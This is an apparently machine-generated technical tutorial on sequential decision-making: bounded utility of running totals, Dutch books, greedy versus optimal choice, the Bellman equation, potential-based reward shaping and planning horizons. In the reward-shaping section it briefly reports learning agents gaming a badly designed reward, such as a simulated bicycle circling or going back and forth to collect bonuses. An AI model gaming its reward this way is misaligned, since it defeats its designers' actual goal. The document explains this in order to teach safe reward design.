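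### Planning with a running total

For other functions, the agent has to carry its running total as part of the state. Write W(s, c) for the best expected final utility from state s with a running total of c. At the end, W(s, c) is f(c). Before that,

W(s, c) = the highest value, over all actions, of expected W(s′, c + u)

where u is the utility of the step and s′ is the next state. With a plain sum, W(s, c) is just c plus a number that depends on s, and the agent can ignore c.

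Koenig and Simmons give an example with costs instead of gains. The utility of a total cost C is −√C, which makes the agent risk-seeking. The agent must choose between a sure further cost of 0.48 and an even chance of 0.10 or 1.00. If it has already incurred a cost of 0.10, the expected utility is −0.762 for the sure cost and −0.748 for the gamble, so it gambles. If it has already incurred 1.00, the expected utilities are −1.217 and −1.232, so it takes the sure cost. A planner that chose the same action regardless of the cost so far would be wrong in one of the two cases.

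This makes planning slower. If every step is worth 0 or 1, there are n + 1 possible totals after n steps, but with arbitrary step utilities nearly every past can have its own total. Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, describe planners that store, for each state of the world, a function from running totals to values. A planner can store a function made of straight pieces as a few numbers, and can use such pieces to approximate other functions as closely as needed.

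Sometimes we want an agent to take the past into account. In another of their examples, a lunar rover has to reach a scientific target before its energy runs out. Its utility is 1 if its total energy use stays within the limit and 0 otherwise. This utility is a bounded function of total energy use, and the rover would plan badly if it ignored how much energy it had already used.

Applying f to each step and adding up the results needs no running total, but it changes the agent's preferences even when nothing is uncertain. Two steps worth 1 each score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while a step worth 3 followed by a step worth 0 scores only 0.75, although its total is higher. An agent that scores steps this way also takes the sure 1 in all ten of the repeated choices, while the agent that applies f to the total prefers ten gambles. The scores also add up without limit, so this method doesn't bound the utility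 of a long sequence.

With an exponential utility function, an agent can plan efficiently without tracking a running total. Koenig and Simmons consider a risk-seeking agent that incurs costs on its way to a goal and has utility γ^(−C) for a total cost of C, where γ here is a number above 1 that sets how strongly the agent seeks risk. A step with cost c multiplies this utility by γ^(−c), which is between 0 and 1. The planner can multiply the probability of each transition by this factor and treat the remaining probability as a chance of permanent failure. The best plan for the original problem is then the one most likely to reach the goal in the altered problem, and any planner that maximises the probability of success can search for it.

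### When the expected utility exists

Applying a bounded function f to the total S doesn't guarantee that an endless plan has an expected utility. Liu and Koenig (2005), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, define this utility as the limit of the expected value of f(S) after n steps as n grows. If the steps are worth +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the total alternates between 1 and 0, so f(S) has no limit unless f(1) = f(0).

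They look for conditions that rule this out in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. If no step has negative utility, or none has positive utility, the total moves in only one direction, so the limit exists for every plan, though it may be infinite if f is unbounded. For worlds with both positive and negative step utilities, they consider the two separately. Some of their results cover only stationary plans, which choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state.

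| Utility function | Condition, for every plan and starting state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The positive or the negative step utilities have a finite expected total | Every stationary plan has a finite expected utility |
| Grows at most linearly | The same | Every stationary plan has an expected utility, possibly infinite |
| Grows at most exponentially | The positive and the negative totals each have a finite expected exponential utility | Every stationary plan has a finite expected utility |
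| Any that never decreases | The positive total has a ceiling, or the negative total a floor, that no possible run can pass | Every plan has an expected utility, possibly infinite |

The proof for bounded functions starts from the fact that an agent with a stationary plan eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves. Under the condition in the first row, either no step utility within such a group is negative or none is positive. The total then either never falls or never rises once the agent is inside, and f(S) converges. The chance that the agent is still outside every such group shrinks geometrically, and because f is bounded, runs where it is still outside contribute less and less to the average.

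The same condition isn't enough for an exponential function, since f(S) can grow as fast as the probability shrinks. In one of Liu and Koenig's examples, with utility 2^S, the expected utility ends up alternating forever between about 2.33 and 2.67.

The condition isn't necessary either. Steps worth +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on violate it, but their total tends to infinity, so a bounded f(S) has a limit. Liu and Koenig conjecture that their results for bounded and linearly growing functions hold for all plans. The best plan may not be stationary when the utility function is non-linear, so it remains open whether the best achievable value always exists.

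Plans can tie in unhelpful ways even when each has a value. In the job-or-training problem without discounting, the totals for both the job and the training grow without limit, so both have utility 1. Bounding the total therefore can't distinguish such endless sequences by how fast they accumulate value. Unbounded losses can also cause ties. In an example from Liu and Koenig, each attempt to reach a goal succeeds half of the time and costs either 1 or 2, depending on the action. With utility −2^C for a total cost of C, both actions have an expected utility of minus infinity, although the lower-cost action is better. With the bounded utility 1/(1 + C), the expected utility is about 0.39 for the lower-cost action and 0.25 for the other.

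### Arguments for bounding the total

An agent that maximises an unbounded expected total can end up chasing tiny chances of vast gains. If it thinks a stranger has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being honest, it will still hand over 5 units when the stranger promises more than 5 trillion in return. If its utility is instead f(S), a function of the total S that runs from 0 to 1, a one-in-a-trillion event can't change its expected utility by more than one trillionth, however large the promise. The St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected total, but with f(S) = S/(1 + S) its expected utility is about 0.764, the same as that of a sure total of about 3.2.

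The philosopher Vann McGee gives a more formal argument in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one even though together they guarantee a loss. For example, suppose someone flips a coin until it lands heads. Bet n applies only if there is an nth flip. The agent then loses 2ⁿ − 1 if that flip lands heads and wins 2ⁿ if it lands tails.

Every bet has a positive expected value, because the flip is fair and the agent would win slightly more than it would lose. But suppose the first heads comes on flip 3. The agent wins 2 and 4 and then loses 7, so it ends up 1 behind. In general, if the first heads comes on flip n, the earlier wins add up to 2ⁿ − 2 and the loss is 2ⁿ − 1. An agent that accepts all the bets therefore loses 1 unless the coin never lands heads, which has probability zero.

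The trick requires stakes that grow without limit. A comment on the forum post *Trust in Bayes* explains that if utilities are bounded, evaluating the bets one at a time agrees with the expected utility of all of them together. For an agent with a bounded f, the expected utility of accepting the first n bets must approach the utility of the sure loss as n grows, so it can't keep rising, and some bet must lower it. With f(S) = S/(1 + |S|), which also covers negative totals, an agent that starts from 0 accepts the first bet and refuses the second.

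One reply is that nobody can make infinitely many bets. McGee acknowledges this in a passage quoted in the forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, but he thinks the argument still matters in theory, because it would be odd if a standard of rationality worked only for agents with finitely many choices. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that an agent with unbounded utilities can lose this way, but they blame its inability to bind itself rather than its utilities.

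One commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compares the bets to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to add up to plus or minus infinity depending on how we group its terms. Nobody concludes from this that there is a largest integer, only that some series have no sum. Another suggests keeping utility unbounded but requiring its expectation to be finite. If each planet is worth 1, and the universe has exactly n planets with probability 1/2ⁿ, the expected value is 2, and it's very unlikely that anyone has enough planets to pay out on the larger bets. The post's author replies that this needs a strange prior that penalises large numbers. I find that reply

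 only partly convincing, since such a prior needn't rule out large numbers. Their probabilities only have to shrink fast enough.

The author favors a bound mainly because of introspection. When they imagine an ideal world, each further improvement seems to add less, as if the world were approaching an optimum. By contrast, someone who only wanted paperclips could always imagine a substantially better world with more of them.

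### Arguments against it

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that avoiding recklessness has drawbacks. Suppose an agent holds a ticket that is certain to pay 1 and is offered a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of winning by 0.99. After 1,000 swaps, the ticket pays 10¹⁰⁰⁰ with a probability of about 0.00004. If every swap is an improvement, and a series of improvements is an improvement overall, the last ticket is better than the first, so the agent gives up a certain prize for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory with this consequence reckless. A theory that rejects one of the swaps is timid, since it passes up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better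 than C.

A bounded f makes the agent timid. With f(S) = S/(1 + S) and a past total of 0, the agent accepts two swaps, which leave it with a 98.01% chance of 100, worth 0.9704. A third swap would lower its chance of winning to 97.03%. Since f never reaches 1, the new ticket is worth less than 0.9703 however large the prize, so the agent refuses the swap.

As everyday examples of the two extremes, Francis, in *Summary*, calls it unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because you have a lottery ticket.

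Near a lower bound, the same flattening makes an agent care little about how much worse the total gets. With f(S) = S/(1 + |S|), suppose a coin flip leads to a total of 1 on heads and −1,000 on tails. The agent would raise the heads total to 2 even if that lowered the tails total to −1,000,000, because the improvement adds 0.167 to f on heads and the deterioration subtracts only 0.001 on tails.

The dependence on the past is harder to accept if the total includes more than the agent's own experience. If the total covers all the value there has ever been, the choice between a sure 1 and a gamble may depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* calls this the Egyptology objection and attributes it to Wilkinson (2020), but suggests that it may matter less in practice, where we usually add value in small amounts and can see the returns diminishing.

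An exponential f avoids the objection as long as there is no discounting, but it doesn't make the agent less timid. With f(S) = 1 − e^(−S), a sure gain of 5 is worth 0.9933 from a past total of 0, so the agent won't exchange it for a 99% chance of any gain, however large. It would make the same choice from any other past total.

According to the same comment, bounding the total can conflict with the interests of individuals. Suppose S is the combined welfare of two people. Under plan A, a coin flip decides which of them gets 3, and the other gets 0. Under plan B, both get 3.1 on heads and 0 on tails. Each person expects 1.5 from plan A and 1.55 from plan B, so both are better off with B in expectation. But the total under plan A is always 3, which is worth 0.75. Plan B is worth half of f(6.2), or about 0.43, so an agent that bounds the total chooses A.

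Most of these problems become less pressing if the bound is very distant. With f(S) = S/(k + S) and k equal to a trillion, the curve is almost straight over ordinary totals, so the agent makes nearly the same everyday choices as one that maximises the expected total. A critic of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objects that a bound of practical size looks like indifference to large numbers, while a very distant one makes no practical difference. The author agrees that the bound is very distant and makes no practical difference, and says it is there for robustness in extreme cases.

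An agent without a bound could also avoid being swayed by tiny chances of huge payoffs by ignoring sufficiently small probabilities. It could still value a guaranteed billion lives a thousand times as much as a guaranteed million. This avoids a ceiling on the value of sure gains, but the agent needs a threshold below which probabilities stop counting.

### Aggregators other than a sum

An agent can also combine its step utilities with a function other than the sum. If the utilities all lie between 0 and 1, so do their maximum, minimum and mean, however long the sequence. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how an agent can still plan step by step with many such functions.

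Step-by-step planning with a discounted sum works because the total from now on equals u + γ × (the total from the next step on). The discounted maximum has the same structure. It is the largest of u₀, γu₁, γ²u₂ and so on, which equals

max(u₀, γ × the discounted maximum from the next step on)

In the job-or-training problem with γ = 0.9, the job is worth 0.5 and training first is worth 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.729, so the agent trains. But how long the higher wage lasts makes no difference to the value, because the first day at that wage already gives the maximum.

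For some functions, the agent needs to keep more than one number. For example, it can't compute the mean of a longer sequence from the mean of the later part unless it also knows how many steps that part has. Tang and colleagues therefore let the agent keep a small set of statistics, with a starting value for the empty sequence, a rule for updating them when a step is added at the front, and a final function that turns them into a single value. For the mean, the statistics are the length and the sum, and the final function divides the sum by the length. For the variance, the agent also keeps the sum of the squares. This method doesn't work for the median, because no fixed number of statistics is enough to compute it exactly.

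If the updating rule always shrinks the difference between two sets of statistics by at least a fixed proportion, the resulting equations provably have only one solution for any given plan, ignoring differences that have zero size under the chosen measure of distance. The discounted maximum meets this condition when γ is below 1.

Evaluating a plan step by step is easier than finding the best one. Suppose sequences are valued by their mean, and a first step worth 0 leads to a choice between one step worth 6 and three steps worth 5 each. From the second step on, the single step is better, with a mean of 6 against 5. Over the whole sequence, the three steps are better, with a mean of 3.75 against 3. Tang and colleagues define an optimal plan as one that is best from every state, so no optimal plan exists here. The discounted maximum doesn't have this problem, because improving the later part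 of a sequence never makes the whole worse.

Random outcomes cause a further difficulty. If each of two steps is independently worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected maximum is 0.75, but the maximum of the expected values is 0.5. The same problem arises when the statistic is a sum S and the final function is a bounded function f, because the agent needs the average of f(S), which the average of S doesn't determine. Tang and colleagues suggest tracking the whole probability distribution of the statistics, but leave most of the theory for such cases to future work.

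Their experiments modify standard reinforcement learning algorithms. In a small grid where every step has a cost and the goal has a reward, the agent using the discounted maximum ignores the costs and favours short paths, while the agent using the discounted minimum avoids risk. In a simulated lunar landing, the ordinary discounted sum produces a smooth descent, the discounted maximum leads to aggressive thrusting and more hard landings, and the discounted minimum leads to a cautious descent. When the researchers subtract the variance from the discounted sum, the lander stays in the air until the mission ends, because landing brings a large reward and crashing a large penalty, and either would increase the variance.

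In the last experiment, an agent invests in 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, using data from 2006 to 2021. The aim is a high Sharpe ratio, the mean return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Over five training runs, the new method averaged a ratio of 1.12 on the test period, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods that use substitute rewards for each step. The results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22, so five runs are too few to establish that the new method is better.

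## When the best immediate action is not the best first step

If an agent adds up its step utilities, the value of any action is the step utility it brings now plus the *continuation value*, the expected total from the next step on if the agent acts as well as it can from there. A greedy agent looks only at the step utility. In the job-or-training problem, it takes the job every day, because the job gives 0.5 and training gives nothing on either of the first two days. Over ten days without discounting, its total is 5.0. An agent that trains for two days and then gets 0.9 on each of the other eight has a total of 7.2.

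### The Bellman equation

Boutilier and colleagues trace Markov decision processes back to work by the mathematician Richard Bellman in 1957, and the equation that joins the two parts bears his name. Write V(s) for the most that the agent can expect to collect from state s on. Then

V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of u(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)

where u(s, a) is the step utility of action a and s′ is the next state. In words, the value of a state is value now plus discounted continuation value, for the best available action. The equation holds because a discounted sum splits into its first term and γ times the rest, and because the rest depends on the past only through s′.

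V appears on both sides of the equation, so the agent needs a known value to start from. If the number of steps is known, it can start at the end, where V is 0 because no reward remains. It finds the best action and its value for every state on the last day, uses those values to do the same for the day before, and continues back to today. The table applies this procedure, called *backward induction*, to the job-or-training problem with γ = 1. The job has the same value for an untrained and a half-trained agent, since taking it leaves both untrained the next day.

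| Days left | Take the job | Train, if untrained | Train, if half-trained | Already trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 9.0 |

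For example, suppose an untrained agent has ten days left. If it trains, it gets 0 today and starts tomorrow half-trained with nine days left. Its best action is then to train again, which is worth 7.2. If it takes the job instead, it gets 0.5 today and starts tomorrow untrained with nine days left, which is worth 6.3, for a total of 6.8. Training is therefore the best first step, but it would not be with four or fewer days left.

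There are 1,024 possible lists of ten actions. Backward induction needs only 60 small calculations, one for each combination of day, state and action. For 30 days, there are more than a billion lists but only 180 calculations.

An endless problem has no last day to work back from, but if γ is below 1, the agent can find V by starting from any bounded guess, putting it into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeating with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9 and step utilities between 0 and 1, a first guess of 0 everywhere is wrong by at most 10, and after 44 passes the error is below 0.1. In the endless job-or-training problem, the values converge to 7.29 for an untrained agent, 8.1 for a half-trained one and 9 for a trained one.

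### How large the immediate advantage has to be

Suppose the greedy action brings δ more than a rival action does now. The rival is the better first step exactly when

γ × (continuation value after the rival − continuation value after the greedy action) > δ

On the first of the ten days, δ is 0.5 and the continuation values are 7.2 after training and 6.3 after the job. The gap of 0.9 is larger than δ, so the agent should train. On the second day, the gap is 7.2 − 5.4 = 1.8, and the agent should train again.

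After one day at the job, the continuation value is 6.3, because the agent can start training tomorrow. It is easy to mistakenly use 4.5, the value of nine more days at the job. Taking the job today and starting training tomorrow gives a total of 6.8, only 0.4 less than the 7.2 from starting training today. Always taking the job gives 2.2 less than starting training today.

If the step utilities lie between 0 and 1, we can sometimes tell that the greedy action is safe without solving the problem. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, note that every value then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). No two continuation values can differ by more than 1/(1 − γ), so after discounting by one step the gap is at most γ/(1 − γ). The greedy action is therefore a best first step whenever

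δ ≥ γ/(1 − γ)

An advantage of about 0.11 is enough when γ = 0.1, 0.25 when γ = 0.2, and 1 when γ = 0.5. The advantage can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing when γ is above 0.5.

We can't improve the bound if we know only γ and the range of the step utilities. Suppose one action brings utility δ now and nothing afterwards, while a second brings nothing now and 1 at every later step. The second is worth γ/(1 − γ), so it is the better first step whenever δ is smaller than that.

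The job has an advantage of 0.5, so the bound guarantees that it is the best first step only up to γ = 1/3. The job can still be the best first step above that limit, and using more information about the problem gives a better guarantee. The agent can always take the job for 0.5 a day and can never earn more than 0.9 a day. Its continuation values therefore differ by at most 0.4/(1 − γ), so the job is the best first step as long as 0.5 ≥ 0.4γ/(1 − γ), which holds up to γ = 5/9. This is the exact limit for a half-trained agent with endless days ahead, since one more day of training followed by the higher wage is worth 0.9γ/(1 − γ) and the job forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). An untrained agent has to wait a day longer for the higher wage, so the job remains its best first step until γ is about 0.745.

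*Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access* (2013) applies the same reasoning to an agent that chooses which radio channels to sense. Each channel switches at random between a good and a bad state. A plan that isn't greedy can do better only by collecting more later, so greedy sensing is optimal if the choice of channel makes little difference to later steps. How much difference it makes depends on how long a channel's state lasts. Suppose a good channel stays good with probability 0.6 and a bad one turns good with probability 0.5. The probability of being good at the next step is then only 0.1 higher for a channel that is good now than for one that is bad now, and only 0.01 higher at the step after that. Even a small immediate advantage can outweigh such small later differences.

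Where no such limit applies, greedy choice can lose almost all of the reward. *Strategies for Milestone-driven Start-ups in Multi-activity Settings* (2026) models an entrepreneur who chooses among several activities to reach a milestone that brings a reward. One simple rule is to always use the most cost-effective activity. In some cases the best policy switches between three activities as the firm's situation changes, and the simple rule's loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole reward.

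### When greedy choice is good enough

If the agent's present action has no effect on what it can get later, all continuation values are equal and the greedy action is optimal for any γ. An action can affect later outcomes by changing what the agent knows as well as by changing the state of the world. For example, an agent that can't influence the weather may still choose an action today to learn something useful for tomorrow.

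*Percentile Policies for Tracking of Markovian Random Processes with Asymmetric Cost* (2017) studies an agent that tries to match a randomly changing quantity and pays different costs for aiming too high and too low. Its choice also affects how much it observes. The paper lists three cases in which greedy choice is optimal:

- The discount factor is 0.
- The quantity is drawn afresh at each step, so that nothing the agent observes today helps it tomorrow.
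- The next value is always the same known one, so that there is nothing left to learn.

Greedy choice can also do fairly well when actions affect each other, as long as the actions have diminishing returns. Suppose an agent may place two sensors in a building with six rooms in a row. Sensor L covers rooms 1 to 3, sensor R covers rooms 4 to 6, and sensor M covers rooms 2 to 5. The step utility of placing a sensor is the number of rooms it newly covers. A greedy agent places M first, for 4 rooms, and then gains only 1 more from either of the others, for a total of 5. The best plan places L and R and covers all 6. M immediately covers 1 more room than L, but the continuation value is 1 after M and 3 after L.

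The greedy agent still gets 5/6 of the best total. In 1978, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that in problems of this kind it always gets at least 1 − 1/e of the best total, or about 63%. The conditions, as Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, restate them, are as follows:

- The agent picks up to k items from a fixed set, and the empty selection is worth 0.
- Adding an item never lowers the value of the selection.
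- Adding an item to a selection raises its value by at least as much as adding the same item to any larger selection that contains it. This property is called *submodularity*.

The proof compares the greedy selection at any point with the best selection of k items. If the agent added all k items from the best selection to what it already has, it would reach at least the best total. By diminishing returns, the separate gains from these k items add up to at least the remaining shortfall, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy pick gains at least as much as that item. Each pick therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the shortfall, and k picks leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best total. For two picks this is 1/4, so the agent is guaranteed 75% of the best total. For ten picks the guarantee is about 65%, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e as k grows.

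Finding the best selection is computationally hard in general. Golovin and Krause cite a 1998 result by Feige that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best selection's value in all such problems, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Golovin and Krause extend the guarantee to agents that observe the result of each pick before they make the next. For instance, if a sensor turns out to be broken, the agent can cover the same rooms again. The guarantee now requires that an item's expected gain, given everything the agent has observed so far, is never negative and never rises as the agent picks and observes more items. An agent that always picks the item with the highest expected gain then gets at least 1 − 1/e of what the best branching plan would get with the same number of picks.

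The guarantee weakens gradually as the agent's picks get worse. If each pick has at least half the expected gain of the best one available, the agent still gets at least 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 39%, of the best possible expected total. A greedy agent with twice as many picks as its rival gets at least 86% of the best expected total the rival could get.

The guarantee fails where items are worth more together than separately. Golovin and Krause describe a treasure hunt in which the location of the treasure is encoded in the states of a whole group of items. Looking at one item alone doesn't bring the agent closer to the treasure, so a greedy agent has no basis for choosing which to look at. They also note that their conditions don't directly cover actions that change the underlying state of the world. The job-or-training problem has both features. A single day of training is worth nothing but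 two consecutive days are valuable, and training changes what the agent can earn.

### Rewriting the step utilities

If the greedy action is wrong because the step utilities leave out later consequences, one remedy is to include some of those consequences in them. Designers of reinforcement learning systems call this *reward shaping* and add extra rewards to guide the agent while it learns. But a carelessly chosen extra reward can change which plan is best.

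Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses can be added to an agent's rewards without changing its best policy. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, which share its title, give an example of a bonus that does change it. A bicycle gets 100 for reaching a goal and −1 for every move before that. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move. Riding one stretch forward and back now brings 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the bicycle does best by going back and forth forever. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

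The safe method is to give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and to add the discounted change in potential to the step utility:

new step utility = u(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each stretch, a forward move still brings 2, but a backward move now brings −4. Moving one stretch forward and then back brings a total of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

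The general proof is a telescoping sum like the one behind Armstrong's step values. Over T steps, the discounted additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes for endless sequences if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. The agent cannot influence the starting state s₀, so every plan's total changes by the same amount and their ranking does not change.

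For sequences that end, the potential has to be 0 in every final state, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) attributes to Grześ. Suppose a half-trained agent has a potential of 1 and a trained one has a potential of 2, and we forget to set these to 0 in the final state. With two days left, training twice would be worth 2 and the job only 1, although the agent would never use its training.

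Ng and colleagues also prove that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number or shifting them, adding potential differences is the only change to the rewards that is safe in every possible world. A designer who knows more about the particular world may be able to make other changes safely.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a potential can give an agent positive bonuses for individual moves around a circle, correcting the claim sometimes made that it gives nothing for going round. With discounting, even a full circle can bring a positive bonus. If γ = 0.9 and a state has a potential of −10, an agent that stays there gets −9 + 10 = 1 extra at every step. The discounted total of these bonuses is 10, which is −Φ(s₀). Every other endless plan from that state gets the same total from the shaping, so the bonuses give the agent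 no reason to stay.

Any bounded potential preserves the ranking of plans, but to make the greedy action correct in every state we need a good one. The ideal choice is Φ = V, the value from the Bellman equation. In the ten-day problem, V depends on the number of days left as well as the state. This is allowed, because potentials may change over time, as Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). The new step utilities for the first two days are:

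| Situation | Take the job | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, untrained | 0.5 + 6.3 − 7.2 = −0.4 | 0 + 7.2 − 7.2 = 0 |
| Day 2, half-trained | 0.5 + 5.4 − 7.2 = −1.3 | 0 + 7.2 − 7.2 = 0 |

The greedy action is now to train on both days. Each new step utility is the loss from an action compared with the best one, so the best plan totals 0. An agent that always takes the job loses 0.4 on each of the first five days and 0.2 on the sixth, for a total of −2.2. The two plans still differ by 2.2, as they did when they totalled 7.2 and 5.0. The new step utilities are still bounded, but they no longer lie between 0 and 1, so we can't apply the earlier safety bound without adjusting it.

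An agent that knows V has already solved the problem, so in practice designers use an estimate of V. In one of Klassen's examples, every step through a grid gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. The agent covers about 0.8 squares per step on average, so a state ten squares from the goal gets a potential of −10/0.8 = −12.5.

Greedy choice may still go wrong when the potentials are only a rough estimate. Suppose they are 1 for half-trained and 2 for trained, but this time drop to 0 after the last day. An untrained agent now gets 1 for training and 0.5 for the job, so a greedy agent correctly trains at the start. But it also trains with two days left, when the job would be better. The job still gives the higher total over the remaining days, because an agent that trains loses the potential it gained at the end.

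Cheng and colleagues point out that ordinary learning algorithms don't benefit fully from a good potential, because they keep searching for distant consequences that the potential already covers. Their method uses an estimate h of V and a number λ between 0 and 1. It lowers the discount factor from γ to λγ and adds (1 − λ)γ × expected h(s′) to each step utility. The agent faces the original problem when λ = 1, and when λ = 0 it greedily maximises u + γ × expected h(s′), which is the Bellman equation with h in place of V. They start with a low λ and raise it as the agent gains experience, so that errors in h matter less over time.

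The estimate h must rank the states correctly, but it needn't come from a good plan. In a small example with ten states in a row, the values from moving at random are a better guide than those from a short-sighted plan. Moving at random earns less from the starting state than the short-sighted plan does, but its values rise in the same direction as the true ones.

### Choosing a plan once or choosing at every step

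So far the agent has chosen one action at a time, using a continuation value that assumes it will choose well later. It could instead compare complete plans at the start, pick the one with the highest expected utility, and follow it without reconsidering. In the ten-day problem, both methods lead it to train for two days.

Under the right conditions, a plan with the highest expected utility also contains a best continuation after every past that has a positive probability. The plan's expected utility is an average over the observations the agent may make, and what the plan prescribes after one observation affects only that observation's term in the average. Replacing the continuation after any such past with a better one would therefore improve the whole plan. Backward induction finds these best continuations one at a time.

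It also takes much less computation. If the agent in the ten-day problem made one of two possible observations each night, a complete plan would have to specify an action for each of 1,023 different pasts, and there would be 2^1023 such plans.

The argument holds even if the utility of a sequence isn't a sum, as long as the later agent evaluates whole sequences, including the steps that have already happened, in the same way as the earlier agent. For example, an agent that values sequences by their mean can depart from its plan if it forgets its first step and averages only the remaining ones. An agent whose discounting makes its preferences shift over time can depart from its plan even with a perfect memory.

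Training on the first day is best only if the agent will train again on the second, so the agent also has to predict its later choices correctly. Suppose it will act greedily from the second day on, whatever it does on the first. If it trains on the first day because it wrongly expects to train again on the second, it gets 0 and then 0.5 on each of the remaining nine days, for a total of 4.5. If it predicts correctly, it finds that both actions have a continuation value of 4.5, so it takes the job on the first day and gets a total of 5.0.

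Finally, the world has to respond to the agent's actions and not to its plan. Suppose a driver who is very good at predicting what people will do finds someone stranded in the desert, and offers a lift only if he predicts that the passenger will pay him in town. Getting home is worth 1 to the passenger, paying costs 0.01, and staying in the desert is worth 0. The plan of paying on arrival is worth 0.99, and the plan of not paying is worth 0 because the driver leaves. Paying is therefore the best complete plan, but a passenger who chooses afresh in town is already safe and does better by keeping the money. The driver foresees this and drives on. What the plan prescribes in town now affects whether the passenger gets there, so it no longer contributes a separate part of the average.

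## How the planning horizon changes behaviour

An agent with a planning horizon of H steps ignores everything that happens after those steps. In the job-or-training problem without discounting, it therefore trains only if its horizon is at least five days.

If the world ends after four days, the job is the right choice. But an agent with a sliding four-day horizon makes the same choice even if the world continues. Each morning it compares 2.0 for the job with 1.8 for training and takes the job, so it never trains, however long it lives. Over 1,000 days it collects 500, while an agent that looks five days ahead trains immediately and collects 898.2.

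The threshold depends on the agent's state. A half-trained agent only has to look three days ahead to prefer more training, because its total value over those days is 1.8 if it finishes training and 1.5 if it doesn't. An agent that looks four days ahead would therefore choose to finish training if someone forced it to do the first day. The threshold also rises with the length of the training. If training took d days, an untrained agent with a horizon of H days would prefer it only if 0.9(H − d) exceeded 0.5H, which means H would have to be more than 2.25d. A ten-day course would require a horizon of at least 23 days.

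### How much a cut-off can cost

With discounting, there is a limit to what an agent can lose by ignoring the distant future. Suppose the step utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let A be the plan that is best over the first H steps and B the plan that is best over the whole endless future. A collects at least as much as B over the first H steps. After that, A collects at least 0, and B collects at most

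γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ)

So A's total is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) below B's. Since the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), the loss is at most a fraction γᴴ of that maximum. To bring this bound below 1%, the agent needs a horizon of at least 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 459 steps for γ = 0.99.

Extra precision requires a comparatively small increase in the planning horizon. With γ = 0.9, a horizon of 88 steps is enough to reduce the possible loss from 1% to 0.01%. *Dual dynamic programming for stochastic programs over an infinite horizon* (2023) has a formula with the same pattern for a broader class of problems. The required horizon grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), but only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

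The argument above applies to an agent that plans once. An agent with a sliding horizon replans at every step and may abandon its old plan, but the same bound holds if no step utility is negative. At each step, the agent could keep the rest of its previous plan, and adding a new step at the far end cannot lower that plan's value. The agent's expected total utility is therefore at least the expected utility of its first H-step plan.

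An agent with a finite horizon can lose almost all the value available to it. Suppose one action gives 0.001 now and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing for H steps and 1 at every later step. An agent with a horizon of H takes the 0.001.

Most problems need a shorter horizon than the general bound. In the job-or-training problem with γ = 0.9, the job is better over five days (2.05 against 1.98 for training), but training is better over six (2.51 against 2.34 for the job). Looking more than six days ahead doesn't change what the agent does, although the general bound is 44 days.

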